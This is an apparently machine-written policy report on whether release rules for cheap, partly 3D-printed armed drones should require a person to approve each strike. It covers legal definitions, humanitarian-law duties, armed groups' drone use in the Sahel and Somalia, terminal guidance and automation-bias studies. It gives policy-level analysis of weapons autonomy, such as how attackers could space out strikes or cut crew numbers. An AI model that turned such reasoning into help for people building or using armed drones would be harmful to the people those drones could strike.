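# Cheap, 3D-printable autonomous drones: should release restrictions require a human in the loop?

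## Autonomous weapons, human control and release restrictions: the basic terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Navies have had some since about 1980, such as radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Small workshops can now build armed drones cheaply, partly on 3D printers, and software can let such a drone pick a target and strike it without anyone approving the strike. The policy question is whether rules on selling, exporting or publishing these drones, their designs and their software should require that a person approve each strike.

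Suppose a company offers a cheap drone in two versions that differ only in their software. Customers can buy either version finished or download the files and print much of it at home. In the approval version, the software may suggest a target by drawing a box around a vehicle on the operator's screen, but the drone cannot strike until the operator approves a strike on that vehicle. In the autonomous version, the user picks a type of target from a menu, such as military trucks, marks an area on a map and launches the drone. The drone then finds a truck and hits it, and the user may learn which truck only afterwards, if at all.

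### From finding a target to striking it

An attack by either version has the same four steps. A person or a machine has to notice an object (finding), work out what it is (identifying), choose it as the target (selecting) and hit it (attacking). Armed forces divide the sequence into smaller steps. NATO's procedure for targets that appear at short notice has seven: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

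Sari argues more broadly that target selection is a gradual narrowing of candidates, and that people do some of the narrowing even for a weapon that makes the final choice alone. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's shorter version of the argument for the Lieber Institute, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to hit). Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, store the radars' signals in a library and set how close a match has to be. After launch, the Harpy searches for emissions, compares them with the library and dives on a matching radar that no person has individually chosen, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting.

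Likewise, a user who ticks "military trucks" in the menu has made a consequential decision by choosing a category, but has not approved a strike on any particular truck. Under the working draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon stays in the autonomous class even if a person set its target parameters. Without that clause, a seller could call almost any weapon human-controlled, because someone always configures it.

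People in this field classify the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the sequence just described. The quickest way to tell the positions apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

- With a human in the loop, nothing happens. The weapon cannot strike until a person approves that particular strike.
- With a human on the loop, the strike goes ahead. A supervising person can stop it, but has to act in time.
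- With a human out of the loop, the strike goes ahead and nobody is in a position to stop it.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses the same three classes. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also uses them but complicates them with "sliding autonomy", where one machine can switch between needing a person and not needing one. A company could sell the example drone this way, as a single product with a setting.

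The middle position, in which a human supervises the weapon, is the hardest to classify. The Pentagon treats a supervised weapon as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input from the operator (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch went further and counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Both classifications seem right for this report, because a drone that strikes unless somebody objects does not meet a requirement that somebody approve the strike.

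"In the loop" also has a looser official meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates it with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" class, which covers weapons that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" selected by an operator. This class includes fire-and-forget missiles, which also meet the strict definition because a person picks the target. Selecting a group may not meet it. If an operator selects a column of ten vehicles, whether that amounts to approving ten strikes depends on how well the operator could see each vehicle. A rule that requires approval for each strike therefore has to specify whether selecting a group counts as approval.

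### Flying alone and choosing alone

Many drones can by themselves hold a position in the wind, follow a route or return home when the radio link drops, but they do not choose targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore argue that calling a whole machine "autonomous" is imprecise, if not meaningless, and that it is more useful to ask which functions it performs alone. The legal and ethical concerns are mainly about autonomous targeting rather than navigation.

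The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses a similar definition. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), neither autonomous navigation nor "locking on" to a pre-defined target is enough to make a weapon autonomous. This matters for cheap drones because a common upgrade is terminal guidance, which is software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight, usually to a target the pilot has already chosen through the camera. A drone that uses terminal guidance this way still has a human in the loop. If the software loses the chosen vehicle and is free to switch to another, the drone no longer has a human in the loop because the software is selecting the target, and a sales page may not show this difference.

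A weapon's sophistication is a poor test of whether it is autonomous. A landmine follows one rule, to explode when something of roughly the right weight presses on it, and the ICRC counts it as a crude autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off with no person deciding. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly notes that the predominant definition is broad enough to cover mundane weapons that have existed for decades. Britain's 2017 definition, which Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduce, was much narrower and reserved the term for systems capable of understanding "higher-level" intent and direction. The autonomous version of the example drone lacks that capability, so a release rule built on the British definition would not restrict it.

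Whether a definition uses "and" or "or" can change which drones count as autonomous weapons. One 2026 U.S. Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention, while a rival bill in the same Congress uses "select and engage". Read literally, the first definition covers a drone that only completes its dive onto a truck the pilot picked, and perhaps also the approval version, whose software identifies trucks and then has to wait for approval. The second definition covers neither. There is no agreed international definition, so anyone drafting a release rule has to choose a definition.

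### Release and use

A release restriction is any rule that limits or sets conditions on the sale, export, publication or download of a product. For small drones it can apply to four things:

- finished drones, which a buyer takes out of the box ready to fly;
- design files, from which someone with a 3D printer can make parts;
- control software, which flies the drone and determines whether it needs approval before a strike;
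- AI models, the trained components that recognise objects in the camera picture and that other software can call on.

A human-in-the-loop condition is a release restriction that allows release only if the product needs a person's approval for each strike. The company could sell the version that requires approval but would have to withhold the autonomous one. The condition clearly makes sense for control software and for a finished drone with that software installed. It is much less clear what it would mean for a design file, since the same printed frame parts fit both versions, or for a model that labels trucks, since either a weapon or a traffic counter could use the labels. Sari separates weapons, which apply force, from decision-support systems, which only inform a person who may then apply it. A recognition model is neither until somebody builds it into something, and a rule that covers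 only "weapons" may miss it.

A release restriction binds makers, sellers, exporters and people who upload files before anyone knows what a given buyer will do, whereas a rule on use governs what the person who launches or commands an attack does with the weapon. A weapon can therefore be legal to release even if some uses of it are illegal. Many countries, for example, allow people to own hunting rifles but prohibit firing them into a crowd.

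The ICRC draws a similar distinction in the law of war, between weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and indiscriminate attacks with weapons that are lawful in other settings. No one may use weapons of the first kind, because nobody can aim them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC's example of an indiscriminate attack is close to the drone case. A user activates an autonomous weapon against a type of enemy troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Trade has separate rules, and the ICRC notes that the Arms Trade Treaty already covers autonomous weapons. States can also cover use and trade in one treaty, as they did in 1997 when they agreed to ban the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

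Whether a drone has a human in the loop does not determine whether its use is lawful. An operator who must approve each strike can still approve one on an ambulance. An autonomous drone might break no rule on use if it operates over open sea where the only ships nearby are enemy warships.

### The duties of an attacker in war

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties often come up in arguments about autonomous weapons.

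- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A drone operator may strike an enemy tank but not the similar-sized lorry in which a family is fleeing.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An operator who finds a single supply truck parked beside a full school bus has to let it go.
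- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. If a bus carried soldiers in the morning, the operator has to check whether it still does before striking it in the afternoon.

Each of these has exceptions. Civilians, for instance, lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. These exceptions create much of the difficulty. As the ICRC points out, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it can look alike to a sensor.

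With the approval version of the drone, a person makes these judgements while looking at a particular vehicle on the screen, and can at least try to work out what it is and who is near it. With the autonomous version, the person has to make them before the drone has found a vehicle. The ICRC says the user must judge, at activation, every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. It accepts that this is feasible only under tight limits, so it wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

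Sari thinks this gets the timing wrong. Attackers must verify the specific target they are attacking, and knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. That check cannot happen before the weapon detects the object. If only people may make legal assessments, and only before launch, then no autonomous weapon could comply with the law, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. Sari would let the machine do part of the checking, provided the operator can anticipate how it will do so and account afterwards for how it did. The machine could also break off the attack when it cannot assess a target, or hand the decision back to a person, though Sari considers handing it back self-defeating because it slows the attack.

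The objection to the ICRC's reasoning is strong, but it gives little support to using the cheap drone. Sari's condition depends on the operator knowing how the system behaves. Someone who has just downloaded the autonomous version, has no test records and doesn't know what the recognition model confuses with a military truck would fail that condition about as badly as the ICRC's.

IHL binds the parties to an armed conflict, including armed groups. It does not cover a lone attacker at a rally or a gang that sends a drone after a rival. Those attacks are crimes under ordinary criminal law. Police who use armed drones outside a conflict are bound by human rights law, which allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and a last resort. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists criminal and terrorist use among the reasons for caution about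 autonomous weapons that target people. The choice between the two versions looks different in these cases, because a murderer who approves each strike satisfies a human-in-the-loop condition. Any effect the condition has on crime must therefore come from something other than the approver's judgement, such as the time and attention that each approval takes.

Low cost changes who can use autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, militaries today mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, usually where civilians are absent and an operator is watching who can intervene. Mines are the exception. These practices come from organisations with trained crews and lawyers, and high prices tend to keep weapons in the hands of such organisations. Cheap drones are within reach of many other users. A single buyer can also afford more drones than one person can supervise, and autonomy becomes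 more tempting as the number of drones per operator grows.

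## What 3D printing and cheap electronics change about access to armed drones

A small armed drone needs a body, electronics to fly it and an explosive. 3D printers have made the body easier to get. Cheap consumer electronics have probably widened access more, because they supply almost everything else on the aircraft. To choose its own target, a drone also needs software, which neither the printers nor the electronics provide.

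Writing about armed groups often conflates drones bought and adapted for attacks, 3D-printed drones, and drones that select their own targets. Bought drones seem to account for nearly all recorded attacks. Printed drones appear in a handful of documented cases, and there is almost no evidence of armed groups using drones that select their own targets.

### Printed parts and bought parts

A home 3D printer can make a drone's frame, brackets and covers, but not its motors, batteries, chips, cameras or explosives. Someone who downloaded the files for the example drone in the previous section would still have to buy everything it needs to fly and see.

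In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Paterson and Khalil (2026) think 3D printing reduces the money, time and expertise people need to modify a drone, but does not transform what a drone can do in the way that automation software or a new power source might. The reduction most helps would-be attackers who have little money, time or expertise.

Frames also don't have to be 3D-printed. Shops sell them ready-made, and furniture factories cut the plywood for the body of one Ukrainian long-range attack drone. Even if a government could remove every frame design from the internet, most people who wanted a drone could still get one.

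Removing printable drone designs from the internet would be very hard. Copying a file costs nothing, hobbyists share designs for others to modify, and a frame for a racing drone looks much like a frame for an armed one. Bought parts are easier to control because they pass through factories, shops and customs, where a government can demand a licence, keep a record or block a sale. The market for finished drones is also concentrated. Paterson and Khalil put one Chinese manufacturer's share of the global consumer market at around 70 percent, so a rule binding that company would cover most consumer drones.

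Controls on bought parts still let some reach makers of armed drones. Investigators who took apart four Iranian-made drones recovered in Ukraine in 2022 found 495 components, most of them made by US-based companies, from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries. Parts for small drones are harder to control because the same motors and chips go into toys and cameras, so a seller often has no reason to suspect a buyer.

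The need for explosives limits attackers more in some places than in others. In a peaceful country such as Belgium, explosives are the most tightly regulated part of an armed drone, and looking for them can bring a plotter to the attention of the police. They are much less of an obstacle in northern Mali. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a study of drone attacks in the dry belt south of the Sahara and around Lake Chad, describes suitable warheads as cheap and widely available across the region, so a printed frame is much easier to turn into a weapon in Mali than in Belgium.

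### What drones cost and how many Ukraine makes

Lyammouri and Milnes put the commercial price of a first-person-view (FPV) drone at several hundred dollars. A pilot steers an FPV drone through its camera, often straight into the target. *From the Middle East to the Sahel* (Muresan, 2026), a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, gives a price of $500 to $700 for the cheaper camera drones that one jihadist group in the Sahel flies. Individuals as well as armies can afford drones at these prices.

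Ukraine has shown how many drones a country can make at such prices. Lyammouri and Milnes cite an estimate that it produced 2.2 million in 2024. That October, President Zelensky said the country had the capacity to make 4 million a year. Neither figure separates drones with printed frames from the rest, so they don't show how much printing contributed.

The 2024 estimate comes to about 250 drones an hour, while Lyammouri and Milnes recorded 245 drone incidents by armed groups across their region in nearly three years. The comparison is rough because an incident can involve several drones, but the gap is very large. Lyammouri and Milnes argue that closing it would take a mobilised industry or a state sponsor, and the Sahel's armed groups have neither. Small civilian workshops make many of Ukraine's FPV drones, but their customer is a government. A low price per drone lets a group afford a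 few attacks but doesn't give it the means to launch thousands.

### Counting drone attacks in Africa

The Sahel and northern Nigeria have some of the best-documented drone use by non-state groups. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, is the most active user and made the region's first documented drone strike by an armed group in September 2023. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a rebel group in northern Mali, strikes less often but with more skill. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) is the main user around Lake Chad.

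Published counts of these groups' drone attacks differ widely. Lyammouri and Milnes drew on news reports, conflict databases and social media, including videos the groups posted. Groups tend to post their successes, so failed attacks are probably missing. The Guardian (2026) and Channel Africa, a South African broadcaster, report figures from ACLED, an organisation that logs political violence worldwide. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, gives a figure from unnamed analysts for the whole continent. The team that monitors sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State for the UN Security Council (2026) relied on what governments told it.

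| Source | What was counted | Where and when | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyammouri and Milnes | Drone incidents by all armed groups | Seven countries, September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 |
| The Guardian, from ACLED | Cases of drone violence by JNIM | Sahel, three years to March 2026 | More than 100 |
| Channel Africa, from ACLED | Drone strikes by JNIM | Burkina Faso and Mali, since 2023 | At least 69 |
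| ADF Magazine | Drone attacks by insurgents | Africa, 2025 | Nearly 60 |
| UN Security Council | Drone attacks by ISWAP | January to October 2025 | 7 |

The two ACLED figures probably differ largely because a "strike" is a narrower category than a "case of drone violence". The gap between ADF Magazine's count and Lyammouri and Milnes's is harder to explain. ADF Magazine's total for 2025 was nearly triple the year before, which implies about 20 attacks in 2024. Lyammouri and Milnes's total of 245 would then require about 165 incidents in the remaining ten months of their period. Either the two sources use different thresholds for counting an incident, or one of them missed many incidents.

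They do agree that drone attacks are increasing. The UN monitors reported seven by ISWAP in ten months, compared with one in all of 2024. Drone attacks are still a small part of what these groups do. The monitors put ISWAP's attacks of every kind at more than 500 over the same ten months.

Almost all the drones in these accounts were bought and then adapted. According to Muresan, JNIM relies mainly on commercial models and learns by experimenting in the field. It mostly drops explosives from reusable drones, which Lyammouri and Milnes interpret as a way to conserve its stock of drones. The FLA favours single-use FPV drones.

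Knowledge of how to build and use drones spreads more easily than the drones themselves. Muresan says it spreads mainly through encrypted channels run by Islamic State and al-Qaeda networks, though a few experienced fighters also moved to the Sahel after Islamic State lost ground in Syria and Iraq. Muresan's paper surveys other people's research, so it is better evidence that these routes exist than of how much knowledge passes along them. Lyammouri and Milnes come closer to measuring the spread. They report that the delay between one group adopting a capability and another adopting it has shrunk to as little as two months.

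States also pass on skills and hardware. In 2024, Ukrainian intelligence reportedly gave the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham about 150 FPV drones and the help of about 20 operators. A rule on commercial sales would not cover such a transfer.

### Somalia and the UN reports

Sanctions monitors told the UN Security Council (2024) that terrorist groups were exploiting 3D printing and developing unmanned weapons, putting "near military-grade capabilities" within their reach. *3D-Printed Warfare* (Elkind, 2026), an article by a former Israeli intelligence analyst, cites the report's more specific finding that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, was experimenting with printing to make weapons and parts for adapting commercial drones. Such experiments are easily confused with the ability to print a fleet of drones, which is far more advanced.

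The largest drone stockpile on record in Somalia belonged to Islamic State's Somali branch, al-Shabaab's smaller rival. A separate UN panel reported to the UN Security Council (2025) that the branch had more than 100 drones by late 2024. On 31 December 2024, it sent a wave of drones armed with explosives against forces from the Puntland region. Those forces later seized drones and other equipment. The panel could not visit Somalia and had not had time to examine what was seized, so it is unclear whether any of the drones had printed parts or what software they ran.

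The same panel's list of al-Shabaab's notable attacks in 2025 includes suicide bombers, gunmen and a roadside bomb aimed at the president's motorcade, but no drones. The panel also found that al-Shabaab had sent fighters to Yemen for training, and it describes courses on rifles, anti-aircraft weapons and bombs. ADF Magazine's *Houthis, al-Shabaab Deepen Deadly Alliance* (2026) quotes a warning that military-grade drones from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, would be a "gamechanger" for the group. That warning is about finished weapons that a state-backed ally might supply, so 3D printing would play little part.

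### Printing by plotters and by armed groups

Paterson and Khalil say that violent plots involving drones have increased sharply over the past five years, but they give no total or counting method. Their evidence is a list of about a dozen cases, running from a Japanese doomsday cult's interest in a remote-controlled helicopter in the 1990s to arrests in Belgium and Australia in late 2025. The cases do cluster in recent years, and in 2024 alone US authorities stopped two planned attacks, one on a Pride parade and one on a power station. But a list of known cases also grows when police and journalists start looking for drones, so it cannot show how fast the threat is rising.

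Some attackers used drones only to scout, as the Christchurch mosque gunman did before the 2019 shootings, while others planned to use them to carry explosives. The Lowy Institute brief concludes that domestic extremists' attempts to use drones as weapons have so far fallen short, but warns against treating that record as the limit of their ambitions.

Two of the recent European cases involved a 3D printer. In 2023 a British court convicted a student in Birmingham who had used one to build a "kamikaze" drone for Islamic State. In October 2025 Belgian police arrested three people in Antwerp over an alleged plot against politicians and found a printer in one suspect's home. Elkind reports that prosecutors believed the suspects meant to print some of the parts for a drone. That drone may never have got past the planning stage.

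Elkind judges that in the short term, printed weapons are a "supplementary or experimental capability" for jihadists. One reason is that jihadist propaganda aimed at lone attackers still promotes knives, vehicles and arson, which are easy to get and rarely arouse suspicion. These are also simpler options than a drone, printed or not, for killing people in a European city.

Printing matters more to a group that holds territory than to a plotter in a flat. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had workshops, recruits and time. It set up its own production sites and printed drone components there, according to Paterson and Khalil, and its drones helped it overthrow the Syrian government in December 2024. Paterson and Khalil also report that the Chin National Army in Myanmar has a dedicated unit that modifies bought drones. They give no count of its drones or attacks, so the unit's scale is unclear from their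 account.

### Drones that choose their own targets

In March 2026, the FLA sent about 25 drones, flown by 18 pilots, in two waves against a military camp at the airport in Gao, northern Mali. It is the attack that sounds most like autonomous warfare, and news of a rebel "swarm" spread quickly. Lyammouri and Milnes also use the word, but only to mean a large coordinated launch. They note that the attack would not meet the definitions used by NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require the drones to be autonomous and to communicate in flight.

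Other FLA footage shows operators adjusting a "lock" on a target after a first hit and striking again as the target moves for cover. If software held that lock, this was a form of terminal guidance, with a person still choosing what to hit.

Armed groups use AI, but mostly for purposes other than autonomous weapons. The UN monitors reported in February 2026 that terrorist groups had become more proficient with AI, primarily in propaganda, and that this was not "a step change in capability". In Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, Lyammouri describes fighters using offline AI tools to produce training material and images, and to help drones avoid detection and jamming. Avoiding jamming keeps a drone in the air, but a person still has to pick the target. The same article cites an ACLED count of 469 armed groups worldwide that have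 deployed drones, but this includes drones of any kind and does not measure the use of autonomous weapons.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a video of a drone hitting a truck rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target. Analysts sometimes cannot even establish whether an attack involved drones. After Islamic State fighters attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026, Serwat (2026) noted in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*, a comment for ACLED, that some reports described drones delivering explosives while others mentioned only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. A few autonomous strikes could have escaped notice, but a large campaign would probably have been revealed by recovered wreckage or the attackers' boasts.

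The evidence so far does not support the claim that anyone can print an autonomous weapon. People can print a frame and buy most of the other parts, but the difficult part is autonomy, which a printer does not help with. Paterson and Khalil say that developing AI-enabled autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. Software that must also recognise a target is unlikely to be easier to develop. Coding is the least durable of these barriers, because people who cannot code can increasingly use AI models to write software. Testing will be harder to shortcut, because someone has to find out what the drone does when it encounters a real truck in bad light.

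All of this applies to people who develop the software themselves. Once someone has built and tested it, other users only need a copy. If the company in the earlier example released its autonomous version, it would hand over the one component that armed groups have not shown they can make. Withholding that software would do far more to keep autonomous weapons scarce than withholding the frame design.

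How much an armed group would gain from autonomous drones depends on what limits it now. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the Gao attack took about 8,600 hours of pilot training, a wider team of around 54 people, and 180 training drones, or seven for every drone flown in the attack. They modeled these figures from Ukrainian training data and adjusted them for conditions in the Sahel, so the true figures could be quite different. If the estimates are even roughly right, training pilots takes a lot of time and equipment, and software that replaced them would help the FLA considerably.

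Lyammouri and Milnes nevertheless think the groups are more likely short of drones than of skill. JNIM's preference for reusable drones fits that view, as does the spread of piloting skill. The share of documented attacks flown by basic operators fell from about 71 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025. If they are right, controls on bought parts would constrain these groups more than a human-in-the-loop condition would.

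Their own account of the April 2026 assault on the city of Kidal is less clear-cut. The FLA's footage shows only four strike runs, which they attribute to a shortage of operators as well as to problems with supply and reliability. Training also uses up drones, so a group that no longer had to train pilots could save many of those drones for attacks. Autonomous software could therefore ease shortages of both pilots and drones, which makes its release matter more than the inventory argument alone would suggest.

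## How a person approves a drone strike, and where that approval fails

If the company in the earlier example withheld its autonomous version, customers would still have the version that needs a person's approval to strike. The protection this gives depends on what that person can see and work out near the end of the flight, and on whether the decision reaches the drone.

### One approval, step by step

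Suppose an operator has flown the approval version to a road where scouts have seen army trucks. The operator watches live video from the drone's camera, along with readings such as battery level and signal strength. The camera points forward, so someone standing well off to one side doesn't appear on the screen.

The software looks for shapes that resemble its training images and draws a box around anything it classifies as a truck. Martyshchenko's *Found It, Hit It*, a report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, Radio Svoboda, cites a user who says the AI can mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see.

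The box only means that the object looks like a truck. The operator still has to judge whose truck it is, whether it carries soldiers or civilians, and who is close enough to be hurt by the explosion. If the operator presses the approve button, the command travels to the drone by radio or cable. The pilot may then steer by hand until impact, or let terminal guidance fly the last stretch.

A pilot can approve a strike within seconds. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted recording of a pilot's display. The signal drops several times, and at 0:56 a message says the drone is awaiting target confirmation. By 1:02 the drone has locked on. Confirmation took six seconds, but the pilot may have been studying the target for some time before the message appeared, so the decision itself may have taken longer.

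Withdrawing an approval is harder than giving it. Kyiv Post reports one maker's description of a lock-on module that can hold a stationary target from up to 500 metres away and a moving one from up to 150 metres, on a drone flying at up to 120 kilometres an hour. At top speed, the drone covers 500 metres in 15 seconds and 150 metres in less than five. The maker says the module can abort an attack in flight, but the operator needs a working link to order one, and terminal guidance is mainly for flights on which the link fails. So under jamming, an approval may be final as soon as the operator gives it. If a child runs into the road three seconds later, the operator may not see the child and could not stop the drone anyway.

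### Jamming, terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable

Jamming drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that jamming was the main reason FPV drones missed, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The signal can also fail without jamming, because hills and buildings block it when a drone drops low to strike.

Terminal guidance gets around this because the pilot can choose the target while the link still works. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to focus tracking on a digital camera. Ukrainian firms sell such software separately for use on many drones, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

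Choosing the target earlier can make the approval worse, though. A pilot who locks on from 400 metres decides while the target is still a small shape on the screen, whereas one who steers all the way in sees it grow and can swerve at the last moment if they notice a red cross or a child.

The official quoted by Reuters said most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent, and predicted a hit rate of about 80 percent for drones with AI. Kyiv Independent reports a similar figure from Yaroslav Azhniuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes a guidance module. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports test launches of the same company's system.

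| Source | Basis of the figure | Hit rate without guidance software | Hit rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor, from Reuters | A Ukrainian official in 2024 | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a forecast) |
| Kyiv Independent | The maker's preliminary results from one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| RBC-Ukraine, from Le Monde | The first ten test launches | Not given | 10 out of 10 |

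None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. One is a forecast, another comes from the person selling the product, and ten launches are too few to estimate a hit rate precisely. A drone that hit 75 percent of the time would still hit all ten targets in about one series out of eighteen. The software probably does raise the hit rate, since it removes what the official named as the main cause of misses.

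If the brigade's figures are right, a unit that used to need five drones per hit now needs between one and two. A person still picks every target, so a human-in-the-loop condition would keep most of this improvement. That weakens the argument that requiring approval means giving up accuracy.

A drone can resist jamming and still be under human control. Some FPV drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, which radio jamming can't disrupt. The pilot receives video and can steer the drone or turn it away until impact. These drones are harder to stop than radio-controlled ones, and the pilot has more control over them than over drones with terminal guidance.

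Cable also has drawbacks. It adds weight, it can snag or break, and the drone can fly only as far as the spool allows. In EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, Azhniuk says that a shortage of fibre is pushing manufacturers and units towards "autonomous solutions", which he describes as cheaper and longer-ranged. He sells the alternative, so he has an interest in saying this, and he seems to mean terminal guidance. His point about range is more serious, because a drone that has to find a moving target far beyond the reach of any cable or radio link can't send what it finds to a person for approval.

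Like the footage from Mali, early clips of supposedly "automated" Ukrainian strikes don't make clear what the software did. TWZ, a defence news site, thought the claims of automation were overblown, because the clips might show only an autopilot holding course after the link broke.

### Short decisions and poor pictures

The operator of an FPV drone has little time to decide on a strike because the battery lasts only minutes. A one-way drone is usually lost even if it hits nothing, so the operator has a reason to approve something before the battery runs out. The operator of a reusable drone that hovers and drops explosives is under less pressure, because they can watch a vehicle for a while and then bring the drone home.

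Radio video also tends to break up as the drone descends towards the target, when the operator most needs a clear picture. Shadows, trees and dusk hide the details that distinguish an army truck from a farmer's. Guidance software can handle some of these conditions better than people can. Kyiv Independent reports that The Fourth Law has worked on keeping a lock on vehicles driving through shadows and soldiers hiding among trees.

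That is useful to a pilot who has already identified the soldier. It is dangerous if the software made the identification, because the operator sees a sharp box around a blur. Pressing "approve" then expresses confidence in the software and adds almost no information about the target. An army can order operators not to approve what they can't make out and punish those who disobey, but someone who has printed a drone at home has no commander to give that order.

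### How many operators a swarm needs

The time each approval takes limits how many strikes one person can review. If 100 drones reach their targets within 60 seconds and each decision takes 20 seconds, one operator can decide only three cases, so the 100 drones need 34 operators.

The answer changes a great deal with the time available and with how long each decision takes:

| Time over which the 100 drones arrive | Operators at 5 seconds per decision | At 20 seconds | At 60 seconds |
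|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 | 34 | 100 |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 17 | 50 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 4 | 10 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that cases arrive in a steady queue, that operators take no breaks and that each drone needs approval only once. If the software is wrong half the time and operators reject its bad suggestions, 100 strikes require 200 decisions, and the number of operators in the original example rises from 34 to 67. If all 100 cases arrive at the same instant and can wait only 15 seconds, no number of operators is enough, because each decision takes 20 seconds.

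The real attack closest to this example is the one on the camp at Gao, where the FLA used 18 pilots for about 25 drones. If those drones had flown themselves to the camp and needed a person only to approve each strike, nine people could have approved all 25 strikes within one minute, at 20 seconds each. So a product that meets a human-in-the-loop condition could still halve the crew for such an attack, though the condition would stop the crew from shrinking to one person.

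An attacker who can choose the timing can easily get around even that limit by spacing out the strikes. One person with 100 drones could send them in over 33 minutes and spend 20 seconds on each. The attack would lose much of its surprise, and the defenders could shoot at the drones one by one, but the person would still make a real decision about each strike. Defenders can't space out their decisions this way, because the enemy decides when the targets arrive. A strict approval requirement therefore most hinders defensive uses, such as shooting down a wave of incoming drones, even though these trouble people least.

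The other way to reduce the number of operators is to give each strike less scrutiny. At two seconds per decision, four people can approve 100 strikes in a minute, but they can probably check very little in that time. Letting an operator approve strikes on a whole column of vehicles with one press has the same effect. A seller could truthfully say that a system that works either way has a human in the loop.

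The same arithmetic creates an incentive to drop approval altogether. Azhniuk told Kyiv Independent that he still hopes full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". Forces cannot grow that much in effect while a person spends 20 seconds on each strike, unless the strikes are far apart in time.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even an operator with enough time and a clear picture may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest tests of this bias in 2022, on 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published the results as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024).

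Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change it. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the participants learned whether the adviser had been through extensive testing or was still being tested.

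The results varied unexpectedly with people's knowledge of AI. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Many buyers of a cheap drone would probably know only a little about AI.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

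Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 percent of these rounds, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. These figures understate the effect of wrong advice because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, a model that adjusts for age, sex, AI background and practice scores predicts that members of the public would switch from a correct answer to a wrong one 18.2 percent of the time, and cadets 8.3 percent of the time.

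The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), while the young members of the public changed theirs about equally often for both. This is encouraging for armies that train their operators and tell them how reliable the software is.

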